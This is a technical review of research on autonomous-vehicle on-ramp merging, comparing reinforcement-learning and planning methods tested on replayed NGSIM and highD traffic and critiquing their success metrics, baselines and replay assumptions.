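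Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a slightly different description of the cost function in the journal version, *Merging in Congested Freeway Traffic Using Multipolicy Decision Making* (Nishi, Doshi and Prokhorov, 2019). By their account, it also favours the middle of the gap, but at the speed of the vehicle ahead, and it has no penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as roughness. The 2017 cost function penalises acceleration but not jerk. In their own experiment, in simulated traffic, a small jerk penalty reduced jerk by 73% while the collision rate stayed at zero. A policy trained without a jerk penalty may therefore be much rougher than it needs to be, and success rates don't measure this.

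### Choosing among three gaps

In the method paper, the researchers choose the gap in advance. The workshop paper adds the choice of gap to the method, using multipolicy decision making. Earlier work on that approach scored each option by simulating the traffic forward, which again requires a model of the other drivers. Nishi and colleagues score the options with the value V instead, because it already estimates the future cost.

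Four successive mainline cars form three gaps. For each gap, the algorithm takes the leader, the follower and the ego vehicle, calculates the four variables and looks up V. It then aims for the gap with the lowest V. One trained network can score all three gaps because only its inputs differ. The calculation takes little compute, and the car can switch gaps on the way.

In all 637 events the human driver had merged into the second gap, evidently because the researchers numbered the gaps around the one the driver took. They do not seem to have dropped events in which drivers chose other gaps, since the method paper, which involves no choice of gap, also has 637 events from the same recording. Because the candidate gaps are centred on one that a person found suitable, the policy can never be more than one gap away from that person's choice. On the road, it would have to identify the candidate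 gaps itself.

The paper illustrates the method with a merge in which the ego vehicle first aims for the second gap and then switches to the first. Nishi and colleagues consider the switch reasonable because the ego vehicle was moving at a very different speed from the car at the front of the second gap and would have had to brake hard to merge behind it. By the paper's numbering, though, the recorded driver chose the second gap, so the policy departed from a human decision that had worked.

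### Success at the merging point

In the method paper, the researchers tested the policy by log replay and counted a merge as successful if the merging car was between the leader and the follower at the merging point.

The researchers also tested each policy only on merges it had not been trained on. They divided the merges at random into five groups of about 127, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test set. The groups are still closely related, because all the merges come from one ramp within 45 minutes, about one every four seconds. A driver who merges in one event may well be the leader or follower in the next, and a random division can put the first event in the training data and the second in the test data. Training on the first half hour and testing on the last 15 minutes would have been a harder test, because the traffic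 became more congested over the period.

The definition of success is lenient. It gives no minimum distance to either neighbour, so if the researchers applied it to cars as points, an ego vehicle overlapping the leader by half a metre would count as a success. It also applies to a single moment, so a car that reaches the right place much too fast succeeds even if it would hit the leader a second later. Triest and colleagues followed the ego vehicle for another 50 m, which would have caught that collision.

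It is also unclear how the definition would apply in the workshop paper, where the ego vehicle can change gaps. If any of the three gaps counted, the ego vehicle would pass wherever it ended up between the first and last of the four mainline cars. If only the gap it was aiming for counted, it could still pass by switching at the last moment to whichever gap was beside it. The cost function encourages this switch because it penalizes being outside the chosen gap about ten times as heavily as being inside it. Either rule should produce very few failures, yet the policy failed in 8% of events. The researchers may have used a stricter rule, or the policy may have switched too late.

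Nishi and colleagues report that the method occasionally fails when the follower accelerates strongly and closes the gap, or when the leader brakes strongly. If the researchers replayed the other cars here too, some of these failures may be artefacts of replay. Others may come from tracking errors in NGSIM, although the researchers smoothed the data with a Kalman filter, which weighs each measured position against a prediction. They don't say how many merges failed in each way, and they give one success rate for the whole recording, which runs from free-flowing traffic to full congestion.

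### The human baseline is a gap

To judge the policy's choice of gap, Nishi and colleagues ran the same learned controller three more times, making it aim for the first gap in every event, then the second, then the third. In the second-gap run, which is the human baseline, a person chose the gap and the learned controller did all the driving. When the policy chose the gap, its average cost and its 92% success rate were similar to those of the second-gap run, and its average cost was lower than in the other two runs.

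The paper's conclusion describes the comparison accurately, setting the 92% against merging success "if the spot is selected by human drivers". The abstract omits this condition, so "comparable to human decision making" reads as a statement about how well people merge.

The recorded drivers have a 100% success rate because the dataset contains only completed merges. If the 92% covers all 637 events, the policy succeeded in about 586 and failed in about 51 where a human driver had merged. That comparison would be unfair to the policy, but it shows how far the baseline is from human performance. When the method paper's controller had to use the gap the driver chose, it failed in 7% of events, although the driver had merged in all of them.

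A baseline of this kind also drops when the controller is worse. Suppose a poor controller completed only 60% of merges into the human-chosen gap. A rule for choosing gaps that also reached 60% would then count as "comparable to human decision making", even though failing 40% of merges would be unacceptable on the road.

The baseline does test the gap rule alone, because both runs use the same controller, but the result is imprecise. According to the text, the policy did better than the second-gap run, but according to the caption and conclusion, the two were comparable. In the method paper, what seems to be the same controller scored 93% when aiming for the same gaps in the same 637 events. If the second-gap run scored below the policy's 92% here, differences in smoothing or training must have moved the result by more than a percentage point. With 637 events, chance alone gives a 92% success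 rate a margin of about two points either way, so the gap rule could be slightly better or slightly worse than the human choice.

The second gap, which the human driver chose, is a demanding standard in replay because it is the only one of the three where the recorded follower had a merging car to make room for. If the policy often chose another gap and still succeeded as often, it may be good at finding openings that the driver passed up. If it chose the driver's gap nearly every time, the two success rates had to be almost equal, because the same controller was driving into the same gaps. The paper does not report how often the two choices agreed.

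## Reinforcement learning on replayed NGSIM merges

Passive actor-critic learned from recordings of merges without driving in them. Triest and colleagues instead trained policies by having them drive in replayed traffic, where crashes are harmless. Their best policy collided in 4.2% of the 127 merges they had kept out of training. Another policy, which differed mainly in that it was trained to set the acceleration directly, collided in 60%.

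### One decision per second

Once a second, the better policy picks a vehicle for the ego vehicle to follow, but it does not control the pedals or steering. It can pick the vehicle directly ahead, either of the two nearest mainline vehicles in front, or the nearest mainline vehicle behind. If it picks a mainline vehicle, the ego vehicle aims for the gap just behind that vehicle.

A hand-written controller does the rest, ten times a second. It sets the acceleration to

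a = 1.5 · (distance to the chosen vehicle − 4 m)

and limits the result to 4.25 m/s² in either direction. At the merge point it steers into the mainline lane even if there is a car alongside, so the policy has to make sure that the ego vehicle arrives there next to a gap.

The formula does not include speed, which makes the controller cruder than IDM. Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 m behind the chosen vehicle in the same lane, travelling at the same speed. The ego vehicle accelerates until it is 4 m away. By then it is about 6 m/s faster and would need another 6 m to lose that speed, so it hits the vehicle in front about 2.4 seconds after the start. The policy can prevent this by choosing a vehicle further back, which makes the controller brake. The policy therefore probably learns, in part, when to switch targets to slow down.

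Reinforcement learning researchers call a choice of this kind a temporally extended action, or option. An option consists of a rule for when it may start, a way of acting while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. Here every option can start at any time and ends after one second. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) applies options to highway driving in general, using separate ones for speed and lane position that have safety and comfort limits built in.

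The reward at each step is

r = 10 · success + 0.05 · (metres travelled since the last step)

where success is 1 when the ego vehicle completes the merge, −1 if it collides and 0 otherwise. Driving 200 m is therefore worth as much as completing the merge. A crash costs ten points and also ends the run, so the policy loses the points for any further progress. The reward has no term for comfort or for the distance to other cars.

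Triest and colleagues trained the policy with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a second network had predicted. Training took six million steps. If each step is one decision and a merge takes about 15 decisions, the policy drove each of the 275 training merges more than a thousand times. The replayed cars move the same way every time, so the policy could have memorised individual merges. Testing it on the held-out merges helps reveal whether it did.

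| Method | Collision rate | Collisions in 127 merges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, direct acceleration control | 60.0% | 76 |
| Slot method | 12.9% | 16 |
| Graphical model | 9.9% | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning, two levels | 4.2% | 5 |

The counts are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. The two-level policy's lead over the graphical model comes to about seven merges.

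### A baseline from the other side of the merge

The slot method dates from the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. It lists the gaps in the target lane, checks which ones the car can reach with acceptable acceleration, and directs the car to the best one. It uses only current positions and speeds, so it can't use a driver's recent behaviour to judge whether that driver is making room.

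The graphical model does use recent behaviour. Dong, Dolan and Litkouhi (2017), in *Interactive Ramp Merging Planning in Autonomous Driving*, designed it for an automated car on the mainline that has to deal with cars coming from the ramp. For each ramp car, the model compares two possible intentions, yielding and not yielding, and gives each a score with three parts:

- how typical the car's latest speed changes are of drivers with that intention in the recording
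- how typical the two cars' arrival times at the merge point are
- how common the intention is in general

The model picks the intention with the higher total. The automated car then normally follows the last ramp car that the model predicts will not yield. For example, if the model predicts that the first of three ramp cars will go ahead and the other two will wait, the automated car leaves room for the first and ignores the others. If the model predicts that the mainline car in front will let in a ramp car further back, the automated car follows that mainline car instead.

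Dong and colleagues trained the model on 70% of 806 groups of NGSIM vehicles and tested it by replaying the rest. The automated car had right of way and did not have to change lanes. It collided in 7.2% of the tests, compared with 15.9% for a version of multipolicy decision making that simulates future traffic.

In *FG-GMM-based Interactive Behavior Estimation for Autonomous Driving Vehicles in Ramp Merging Control*, Lyu, Dong and Dolan (2020) argue that it doesn't matter which of the two cars is automated, because both have to arrive at the merge point at different times. Both cars do face that constraint, but the ramp driver runs out of road and is supposed to give way, while the mainline driver can carry on. A model that has learned how ramp drivers slow down when they yield may therefore be wrong about a mainline driver.

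Triest and colleagues moved the graphical model to the ramp, where it had to predict whether mainline cars would yield. At first it merged too aggressively, which they attributed to ramp traffic being much faster than mainline traffic. Lowering the maximum acceleration from 4.25 to 3.25 m/s², with the braking limit unchanged, improved the model to the 9.9% in the table. They also gave it a simpler rule for merges without a mainline car close ahead. These changes helped the baseline, so they did not bias the comparison against it. But since a lower acceleration limit reduced its collisions, the controller, rather than wrong predictions about who would yield, probably caused some of them.

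*Smooth Behavioral Estimation For Ramp Merging Control In Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Dolan and Litkouhi, 2018) had already strengthened the graphical model by dropping the fixed merge point and calculating speeds from smoothed positions. With the automated car again on the mainline, the collision rate fell from 8.7% to 3.6% on US-101 and from 7.6% to 5.3% on I-80. These rates are close to the two-level policy's 4.2%, although the tests were different. Triest and colleagues cite this version but do not test it. Lyu and colleagues also leave it out of their comparison, where their own method has the lowest collision rates, 7.3% and 7.0%.

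### Why direct control collided so often

The direct policy follows a fixed path and decides how to accelerate five times a second. It can leave the acceleration as it is, raise or lower it by 0.5 or 1 m/s², or set it to 0 or −4 m/s².

Triest and colleagues give two reasons for the direct policy's failure. One is that choosing a vehicle to follow makes exploration easier and requires fewer decisions. In a 15-second merge, the two-level policy makes 15 choices among four vehicles, which allows about a billion different sequences. The direct policy makes 75 choices among seven actions, which allows about 10⁶³. Even random choices of vehicle produce something like driving, because the controller always keeps a distance from some car. Random changes in acceleration usually don't, so the direct policy rarely encounters a good merge to learn from.

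Their other reason is that real drivers are more complex than simulated ones. Policies with similar actions had worked in other researchers' simulators, where formulas controlled the traffic, but those simulated drivers could also react to the ego vehicle. The direct policy received an estimate of how cooperative each driver was, which had helped in a simulator where cooperative drivers made room. Replayed drivers can't make room, even if they are estimated to be cooperative. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to test the same policy in simulated traffic as well.

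Direct control has also done much better in other work on NGSIM. Passive actor-critic, which sets the acceleration directly, succeeded in more than 90% of I-80 merges, but its definition of success was lenient and its cost function provided far more guidance.

The training algorithm may matter too. In a 2023 experiment, researchers replayed the I-80 recording in SMARTS, an open-source driving simulator, and trained two policies that control acceleration and steering directly, using the same network, inputs and reward for both. The policy trained with A2C, the algorithm Triest and colleagues used, completed 38 of 100 test drives. The policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update, completed 84. A direct policy trained with PPO might therefore have done much better on the 127 merges.

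### An 84% that is mostly not about merging

The 84% success rate in the SMARTS experiment mostly reflects drives that didn't require a merge, although many merge studies use the same recording. The researchers picked the ego vehicle at random from all 3,366 vehicles, most of which were on the mainline from the start. A drive counted as a success if the ego vehicle reached the end of a road about 310 m long. For most vehicles, this only required staying in lane and not hitting the car in front.

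Most of the collisions happened when the ego vehicle started in the rightmost lane and had to merge. The researchers report that the success rate for merging was below average but don't give the figure. Nishi and colleagues found 637 merges in the same recording, and at that rate, roughly 19 of the 100 test drives would have started on the ramp. If more than half of the 16 failures happened in those drives, the policy failed in about half of its merges, possibly more.

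The reward made merging harder to learn because it gave points for staying near the centre of the lane. The policy also got little practice at merging, since few training drives began on the ramp. The researchers don't mention keeping any traffic out of training, so the policy may have been tested on the same cars it was trained with. They call the 84% comparable to related work, but the two results they compare it with, both a little over 80%, come from a roundabout and from city driving.

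### How far the 4.2% can be trusted

Triest and colleagues tried many training settings for each of their reinforcement-learning methods and reported the best result on the held-out merges. This makes the result look better than it would be on new merges. Suppose ten equally good settings collide, by chance, in four to eight of the 127 merges. Reporting only the best setting would give a collision rate of 3.1%, although the average is nearer 4.7%. Choosing the settings on a separate set of merges would have avoided this. The effect is far too small to explain the difference between 60% and 4.2%, but it could account for part of the lead over the graphical model, which they adjusted without a comparable search.

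They also varied the reward and added random noise, either to what the policy observes or to the controller's settings.

| Two-level policy | Collision rate without noise in the test | With noise in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained with observation noise, standard deviation 1 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained with observation noise, standard deviation 3 | 8.9% | 8.7% |
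| Trained with varying controller settings | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for progress only | 8.2% | |
| Reward for success only | 9.5% | |

Noise in the test hardly affected the policy, even though a standard deviation of 1 means a typical position error of about a metre, which is more than enough to matter in a tight gap. But the noise was random, while NGSIM's tracking errors persist. A policy that decides again every second can recover from a single bad observation, but not from a car whose recorded position is consistently wrong.

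Triest and colleagues conclude that training with noisy observations made no significant difference. That fits their results for the smaller amount of noise, but the collision rate doubled with the larger amount.

Surprisingly, the version rewarded only for progress collided less often than the graphical model, even though it had no bonus for merging or penalty for crashing. It could learn to avoid crashes because a crash ends the run, and the policy then stops earning reward. The version rewarded only for success gets no feedback until the end of a merge, and it did slightly worse. Both versions lose most of the two-level policy's lead over the graphical model, so that lead depends on the reward as well as on the two-level design.

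The paper doesn't break down the five or so collisions, so some of them may be artefacts of replay. On the other hand, the policy can brake hard on the ramp without risk, because there is never a vehicle behind it. The controller also aims to stay only 4 m behind the leader, which is half a second of driving at 8 m/s, roughly the average speed in NGSIM. This helps in replay because it leaves as much room as possible for a follower that can't brake. On a real road it would be tailgating, which the collision rate doesn't measure.

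A merging policy that is safe among cars that never react may be unsafe among cars that do. A follower may speed up to close the gap, or slow down to let the ego vehicle in just as it brakes to drop behind. Researchers sometimes still defend unresponsive traffic as the harder test. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging*, Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022) argue that a policy that stays safe in such traffic will also be safe among cars that react, which would follow if drivers' reactions always made room for the ego vehicle. Their method builds safety limits into training, and they train one version on I-80 merges between two cars. For that version they show an example trajectory in which the ego vehicle keeps its distance, but they give no success rate.

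### Imitation with a safety limit

Triest, Villaflor and Dolan tried imitation a year before their two-level policy. Their 2019 poster, *Low-Level Continuous Control for Highway Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, describes a policy trained on NGSIM merges with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, one network drives while another learns to distinguish its driving from recorded human driving. The driving network earns a reward when the other classifies its driving as human.

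On its own, the imitation policy succeeded in 62% of merges. It succeeded in 91% when the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) set safe bounds on its acceleration. The policy still proposed the acceleration, but it could no longer accelerate into the car ahead when IDM required braking.

The poster gives no result for IDM alone, so the 91% shows that the combination works, but not that the policy learned to merge from people. How much imitation contributed depends on whether IDM alone would have managed, say, 85%, in which case it added very little, or would have got stuck on the ramp, in which case imitation made the car merge. The two-level policy similarly relies on a hand-written rule, but comparing it with the graphical model provides a partial check, since the graphical model appears to use the same controller and still collides more than twice as often.

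Triest and colleagues conclude that imitation with IDM performs about as well as other methods. They list success rates of 92.4% for the graphical model and 84.2% for an older method of estimating intentions. These are exactly 100% minus the I-80 failure rates that Dong and colleagues published in 2018 (7.6% and 15.8%), so Triest and colleagues probably copied them from tests in which the automated car was on the mainline. When they later ran the graphical model on the ramp themselves, it succeeded in about 90% of merges, so their conclusion holds up reasonably well. But the poster doesn't define success, and a 91% success rate that counts cars stuck on the ramp as failures would mean something different from a 90% rate that counts only collisions as failures.

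### Newer policies on the same recording

Much of the recent work on learned merging doesn't use replay. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* tests its policy among IDM cars on a simulated ramp with a 70 m merge zone, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) also uses simulated traffic. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses NGSIM, but for ordinary lane changes.

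Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, return to merges on I-80. They train entirely in simulation, with one ramp car and eight mainline cars that all learn at once and share a network. Each car is rewarded for driving close to 15 m/s, accelerating gently and keeping clear of the others. The rewards are designed so that whenever one car gains by changing its own behaviour, a shared score rises by the same amount. Training can then maximise the shared score. At its maximum, the cars are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning no car could do better by changing only its own driving.

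A second policy, trained alone among IDM cars, served as a comparison. Each policy then replaced the merging driver in 100 scenarios from I-80.

| | Recorded driver | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 merges | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Average smallest distance to another car | 9.5 m | 10.5 m | 11.5 m |
| Average speed | 7.9 m/s | 6.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| Average acceleration, ignoring sign | 1.13 m/s² | 1.73 m/s² | 0.71 m/s² |
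| Average jerk, ignoring sign | 2.63 m/s³ | 4.07 m/s³ | 0.73 m/s³ |

Both policies set the acceleration directly, so the 3.6% is further evidence that direct control can work in recorded traffic. Neither policy was trained on the recording, so neither could have memorised its merges, although Yan and Liu matched the road layout and some model settings to the recording.

The zero in the last column is harder to interpret. In simulation, the jointly trained policy had no collisions among cars that reacted to it. Among cars that held a constant speed, it collided in an average of 15.4 of 500 tests, and the policy trained alone collided in 15.6. Recorded cars don't react to the policy either, so a similar rate of about 3% would not have been surprising on I-80. The recorded traffic may have been easier because its drivers had already made room for the human driver who merged. In one merge illustrated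 in the paper, the human driver tries to merge ahead of a car that doesn't yield, then has to merge behind it. From the start, the policy heads for the space behind that car, where the recorded traffic had let the human driver in.

Yan and Liu conclude that their policy outperforms the recorded drivers in safety, energy use and comfort. It kept a larger distance than they did but drove about 10% slower. The comparison may also overstate the policy's advantage in comfort, because some of the roughness in the human data could be tracking error that smoothing did not remove.

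## Planner and recorded driver from the same starting point

Yan and Liu compared their policies with human drivers using averages over 100 merges. Researchers can also compare each merge separately, because the ego vehicle starts with the recorded driver's position and speed and meets the same cars. This removes one source of chance, since neither gets an easier start. Overlapping teams linked to the University of Michigan and Ford have run such comparisons with several planners and report that their planners merge faster than people or keep a larger distance.

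The main results come from two 2023 papers that use the same 75 merging vehicles, all from the only ramp in highD. Xiao Li and colleagues first tested a planner with only five actions: hold speed, accelerate, brake, steer left or steer right. Their later paper, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction …* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), replaces these actions with a search through up to 225 smooth trajectories, each six seconds long. Both planners use nearly the same driver model to predict how the mainline cars will move.

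### A driver described by weights

In the model, every driver collects a personal reward

r = (0 if there is a collision, otherwise 1) · (w₁·h + w₂·τ + w₃·e)

Here h is high when the time-to-collision with the vehicle ahead is long, τ is high when the driver makes good progress, and e is high when the driver holds speed and stays in lane. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ between drivers. A driver who puts all the weight on e drives at a constant speed, while one who puts it all on h may change lanes to get away from a slow truck.

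A second set of weights describes how much the driver cares about other people's rewards. Psychologists call this social value orientation and measure it by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ and give each driver the utility

cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other driver's reward)

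An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and ignores the other driver. A prosocial driver has an angle of 45° and values both rewards equally. An altruistic driver has an angle of 90°. A competitive driver has an angle of −45° and gains from the other's loss. Xiao Li and colleagues use only these four angles.

Suppose a follower can either hold its speed, which is worth 1.0 to its driver and 0.2 to the driver on the ramp, or slow down, which is worth 0.7 and 0.8. The four types would score the options as follows:

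| Type | Weight on own and other's reward | Hold speed | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Prosocial | ½ and ½ | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Egoistic | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Competitive | ½ and −½ | 0.40 | −0.05 |

The first two types make room and the other two don't, although all four have the same personal reward.

Some evidence suggests that this extra variable helps predict real drivers. Schwarting and colleagues predicted the paths of cars in 92 merges on US-101. A model in which egoistic drivers respond to one another had a 5% lower squared error than a model that treats each car on its own. Estimating each driver's angle as the merge went on raised the improvement to 25%. They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. This may reflect the situation more than the person, because a driver running out of road has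 more reason to insist on merging.

### Estimating the type from motion

The ego vehicle can't observe other drivers' weights, so it estimates them from how each car moves. The researchers allow seven combinations of personal weights for each of the egoistic, prosocial and competitive types. An altruistic driver ignores the personal reward, so that type needs only one version, which makes 22 versions in total.

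A Bayesian filter starts by giving all 22 driver types the same probability. After each new observation, it multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to move the way the car just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the model, drivers usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest score. The probability of an option is proportional to e raised to its score.

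With the scores in the table, the probability of slowing down is 65% for an altruistic driver, 54% for a prosocial one, 43% for an egoistic one and 39% for a competitive one. If the filter includes only these four types and the follower slows down once, the probability that the follower is altruistic rises from 25% to just 32%. After five such choices in a row, which take two and a half seconds at two updates per second, it reaches 62%, and the probability that the follower is competitive falls to 5%. A merge is often over by then, so the planner usually has to act on a rough estimate.

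The estimate doesn't have to identify the driver's motive, because a driver who changes lanes out of kindness leaves the same opening as one who does it for selfish reasons. In a simulated scene from the five-action paper, an egoistic driver changes lanes to get more space ahead, and the ego vehicle merges into the opening.

### What the network learns

For one driver, the model has to average over everything the neighbouring cars might do, which is slow to compute during a drive. The later paper therefore trains a neural network to approximate the model's probabilities faster. Xiao Li and colleagues drew random vehicles and moments from highD, assigned each vehicle a random type, and used the model to calculate the probability of each of the 225 trajectories. They generated 183,679 examples this way and trained the network to reproduce the probabilities.

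So the network imitates the researchers' formulas, not human drivers. highD supplies realistic positions and speeds for the examples, and a few settings such as the usual duration of a lane change. The researchers wrote the rewards and the four social types by hand, and the five-action planner has no network. Neither planner is a learned policy in the sense of the reinforcement-learning experiments, though the later one has a learned part.

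The driver model itself was also checked against people, on 6,774 stretches of recorded driving. Its average position error stayed below 4 m for predictions up to nine seconds ahead. But much of the driving in highD is steady, and the paper doesn't report how well a simple constant-speed prediction would have done.

The ego vehicle's own action comes from a tree search, so called because many of the trajectories begin the same way and then branch. Every half second, the search goes through these steps:

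1. It discards trajectories that would leave the road.
2. For each nearby car, it combines the network's predictions for all 22 types, weighted by their current probabilities.
3. It checks the ego vehicle's trajectories piece by piece against these predictions. If a piece has more than a 50% chance of ending in a collision, it drops every trajectory that contains that piece.
4. It adds up the progress that each remaining trajectory makes, counting less where a collision is more likely.
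5. The ego vehicle follows the best trajectory for half a second, and the search starts again.

A 50% limit is very permissive, but a risky trajectory also loses reward, and the ego vehicle can still abandon a lane change halfway through.

The planner's reward includes only progress and avoiding collisions. In the driver model's terms, the planner is an egoistic driver with all the weight on travel time and none on a longer time-to-collision or gentle acceleration. Xiao Li and colleagues mention that the reward could include other drivers' travel time, to reduce the congestion that a merge causes, but they didn't include it in these tests. *RACE-SM* (2024), a merging policy trained by reinforcement learning, uses social value orientation to include the effect on surrounding vehicles in its reward.

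Both planners also predict other drivers' paths without allowing for their reactions to the planned manoeuvre. Xiao Li and colleagues state this for the five-action planner, and the later paper's formulas likewise compare every candidate trajectory with the same predicted paths for the follower. If the follower does react, the planner can only account for it at the next update. Log replay suits such a planner unusually well because a replayed follower doesn't react either.

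### 75 merges out of 75

For each test, Xiao Li and colleagues placed the ego vehicle where the recorded driver first appeared on the ramp, at the same speed. All other cars followed their recorded paths, and the ego vehicle ignored the car it was replacing. A merge counted as a success if the ego vehicle reached the mainline before the end of the ramp without hitting another vehicle or the edge of the road. Success did not require a minimum distance to the neighbouring cars.

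Both planners succeeded in all 75 merges, but 75 is too few to rule out a failure rate of a few per cent. Because the scores were identical, the test also can't show what the network and the finer choice of trajectories contributed. A much simpler method might have scored 100% too, but the researchers didn't run one on these merges.

The merge times suggest that most of the tests were easy. The tree-search planner finished 64 of the 75 merges within five seconds, and its lane changes take four seconds by design. In those merges, it therefore found a gap and started to move over within about a second.

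*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes an older planner from the same circle of researchers, tested under harder conditions. It estimates only whether each mainline driver intends to go ahead or yield. Unlike the two highD planners, it predicts how other drivers would respond to each of its possible manoeuvres. In 198 replayed merges from the morning rush hour on US-101, it succeeded 193 times (97.5%), failed to merge four times and collided once. The paper attributes the failures mainly to uncertainty about other drivers' intentions and to traffic too dense to leave a safe space.

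Rush-hour traffic in Los Angeles is much denser than traffic on a German motorway, so the 97.5% and 100% results don't show that the newer planners are better. Xiao Li and colleagues compared the five-action planner directly with the older one, but only in one simulated scene where their own driver model controlled the other cars. The five-action planner merged sooner there.

### What "faster than the human drivers" consists of

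The later paper plots the planner's merge times next to those of the recorded drivers and reports that the planner was faster. It illustrates this with two merges, which took the planner 5.2 and 5.72 seconds. The text gives no average difference.

Part of the planner's lead may come from the duration of its lane change. Most drivers in highD take between four and six seconds to change lanes, and the researchers set the planner's lane change to four seconds. If a person and the planner start moving over at the same time, the planner can finish up to two seconds earlier without making a better decision.

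The planner may also accelerate harder than the recorded driver. Its limit is 6 m/s², enough to go from standstill to 100 km/h in under five seconds and more than most cars can manage at motorway speed. Its reward doesn't penalize acceleration, and the simulated car follows the planned trajectory perfectly in these tests. The paper doesn't report how hard the car accelerated.

A person may prefer to wait. Suppose the ego vehicle enters at 22 m/s, 15 m ahead of a follower travelling at 25 m/s. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it matches the follower's speed after two seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 12 m, or less than half a second of driving. The test counts this as a success and counts a driver who lets the follower pass and merges behind it three seconds later as slower, though many instructors would prefer the slower merge.

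On a real road, the follower in this example would probably brake to get some distance back, and so might the cars behind it. In replay, it drives as recorded, so the results include the planner's full benefit from merging early but omit the main drawback, which is the disruption to the drivers behind.

In the 5.72-second example, the planner also uses room that a driver made for someone else. In the recording, a mainline car changes lanes, and Xiao Li and colleagues interpret this as helping the driver on the ramp. In the replay, the ego vehicle replaces that ramp driver's car, detects the lane change and moves into the space. The researchers describe this as the planner correctly interpreting a driver who yields, but the mainline car would have changed lanes whatever the ego vehicle did.

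Holley and colleagues model two reactions to a merging car, changing lanes and yielding. A lane change is easy to notice in a plot, but a follower who eases off slightly is much harder to spot, and the space this leaves helps the planner just as much.

*On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* separates "courteous" merges from "rude" ones. In courteous merges, surrounding vehicles give way and the merging car hardly has to change its speed. In rude merges, the surrounding vehicles keep the merging car beside the line at low speed, sometimes almost at a standstill. So replaying a courteous merge is probably a much easier test than replaying a rude one.

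There is still a reasonable case for the planner. It avoided a collision 75 times among recorded cars that, as Xiao Li and colleagues acknowledge, don't respond to the ego vehicle and so would not have braked for it. They also point out that stopping on the ramp beside fast traffic can be dangerous, so merging promptly is partly for safety.

The strongest evidence for the planner comes from a separate test in the driving simulator Carla, where the other cars react to the merging vehicle. The planner attempted 50 merges at each of four settings for how likely mainline cars were to yield, and it succeeded in all 200, usually in under nine seconds. At the lowest setting, no car made room for a vehicle on the ramp, although cars still slowed for a vehicle ahead of them. In one example with dense traffic, with a car about every 18 m moving at roughly 24 km/h, the ego vehicle tried one gap, gave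 up and merged into the next.

The planner merged in Carla without a human driver having prepared the gaps, so it can evidently manage without that help, at least among simulated drivers. However, no human driver took part in the Carla comparison, so the claim that the planner is faster than people is based only on the replayed merges.

### Distance and speed on Interstate 80

Mushuang Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving*, compared their planner with recorded drivers on both average speed and the smallest distance along the road to another vehicle. This is better than comparing timing alone, because a planner can easily improve one of these measures by worsening the other.

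Their planner treats traffic as a potential game, the same kind of game that Yan and Liu used for training. Each car has a cost for departing from its desired speed and position, and each pair of cars shares a cost that grows as they get closer. Without any training, the planner finds the combination of actions with the lowest total cost and uses it to predict the other drivers.

Real drivers won't match these assumed costs exactly, so the planner uses its latest prediction error to correct its next predictions. If it expected the follower to brake at 1 m/s² and the follower held its speed, the planner adds 1 m/s² to its next acceleration predictions for that car. In 500 simulated encounters on a narrow road with drivers more aggressive than expected, the planner collided 264 times without this correction and never with it.

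To compare the planner with human drivers, the researchers took ten merging vehicles from I-80 and replayed the recorded movements of the surrounding cars. The planner completed all ten merges, as did the human drivers.

| Merge | Smallest distance, driver | Smallest distance, planner | Average speed, driver | Average speed, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m | 16 m | 13 m/s | 13 m/s |
| 2 | 21 m | 29 m | 13 m/s | 13 m/s |
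| 3 | 85 m | 79 m | 20 m/s | 19 m/s |
| 4 | 12 m | 19 m | 13 m/s | 13 m/s |
| 5 | 35 m | 37 m | 13 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 6 | 12 m | 21 m | 13 m/s | 13 m/s |
| 7 | 25 m | 20 m | 14 m/s | 14 m/s |
| 8 | 12 m | 16 m | 12 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 9 | 8 m | 10 m | 12 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 10 | 12 m | 14 m | 7 m/s | 7 m/s |

The planner kept a larger distance than the human driver in eight of the ten merges, at almost the same speed. Mushuang Liu and colleagues conclude that the planner was safer wherever the smallest distance was under 40 m. By their own figures, this holds for eight of the nine merges in that range, but not for merge 7, where the driver kept 25 m and the planner 20 m.

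In three of those eight, the difference is only 2 m, small enough for NGSIM's tracking errors to matter. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the ten merges, although Nishi and colleagues found 637 in the same recording. Most of the ten took place at around 13 m/s, well above NGSIM's typical speed of about 8 m/s, so they probably don't represent its densest traffic.

This planner's cost function includes distance to other cars, and travel time is the main part of the highD planner's reward. Each planner did better than people on the quantity it was designed to optimise. The recorded drivers were weighing time, distance, comfort and courtesy in unmeasured proportions, and had to do so before knowing whether the follower would let them in.

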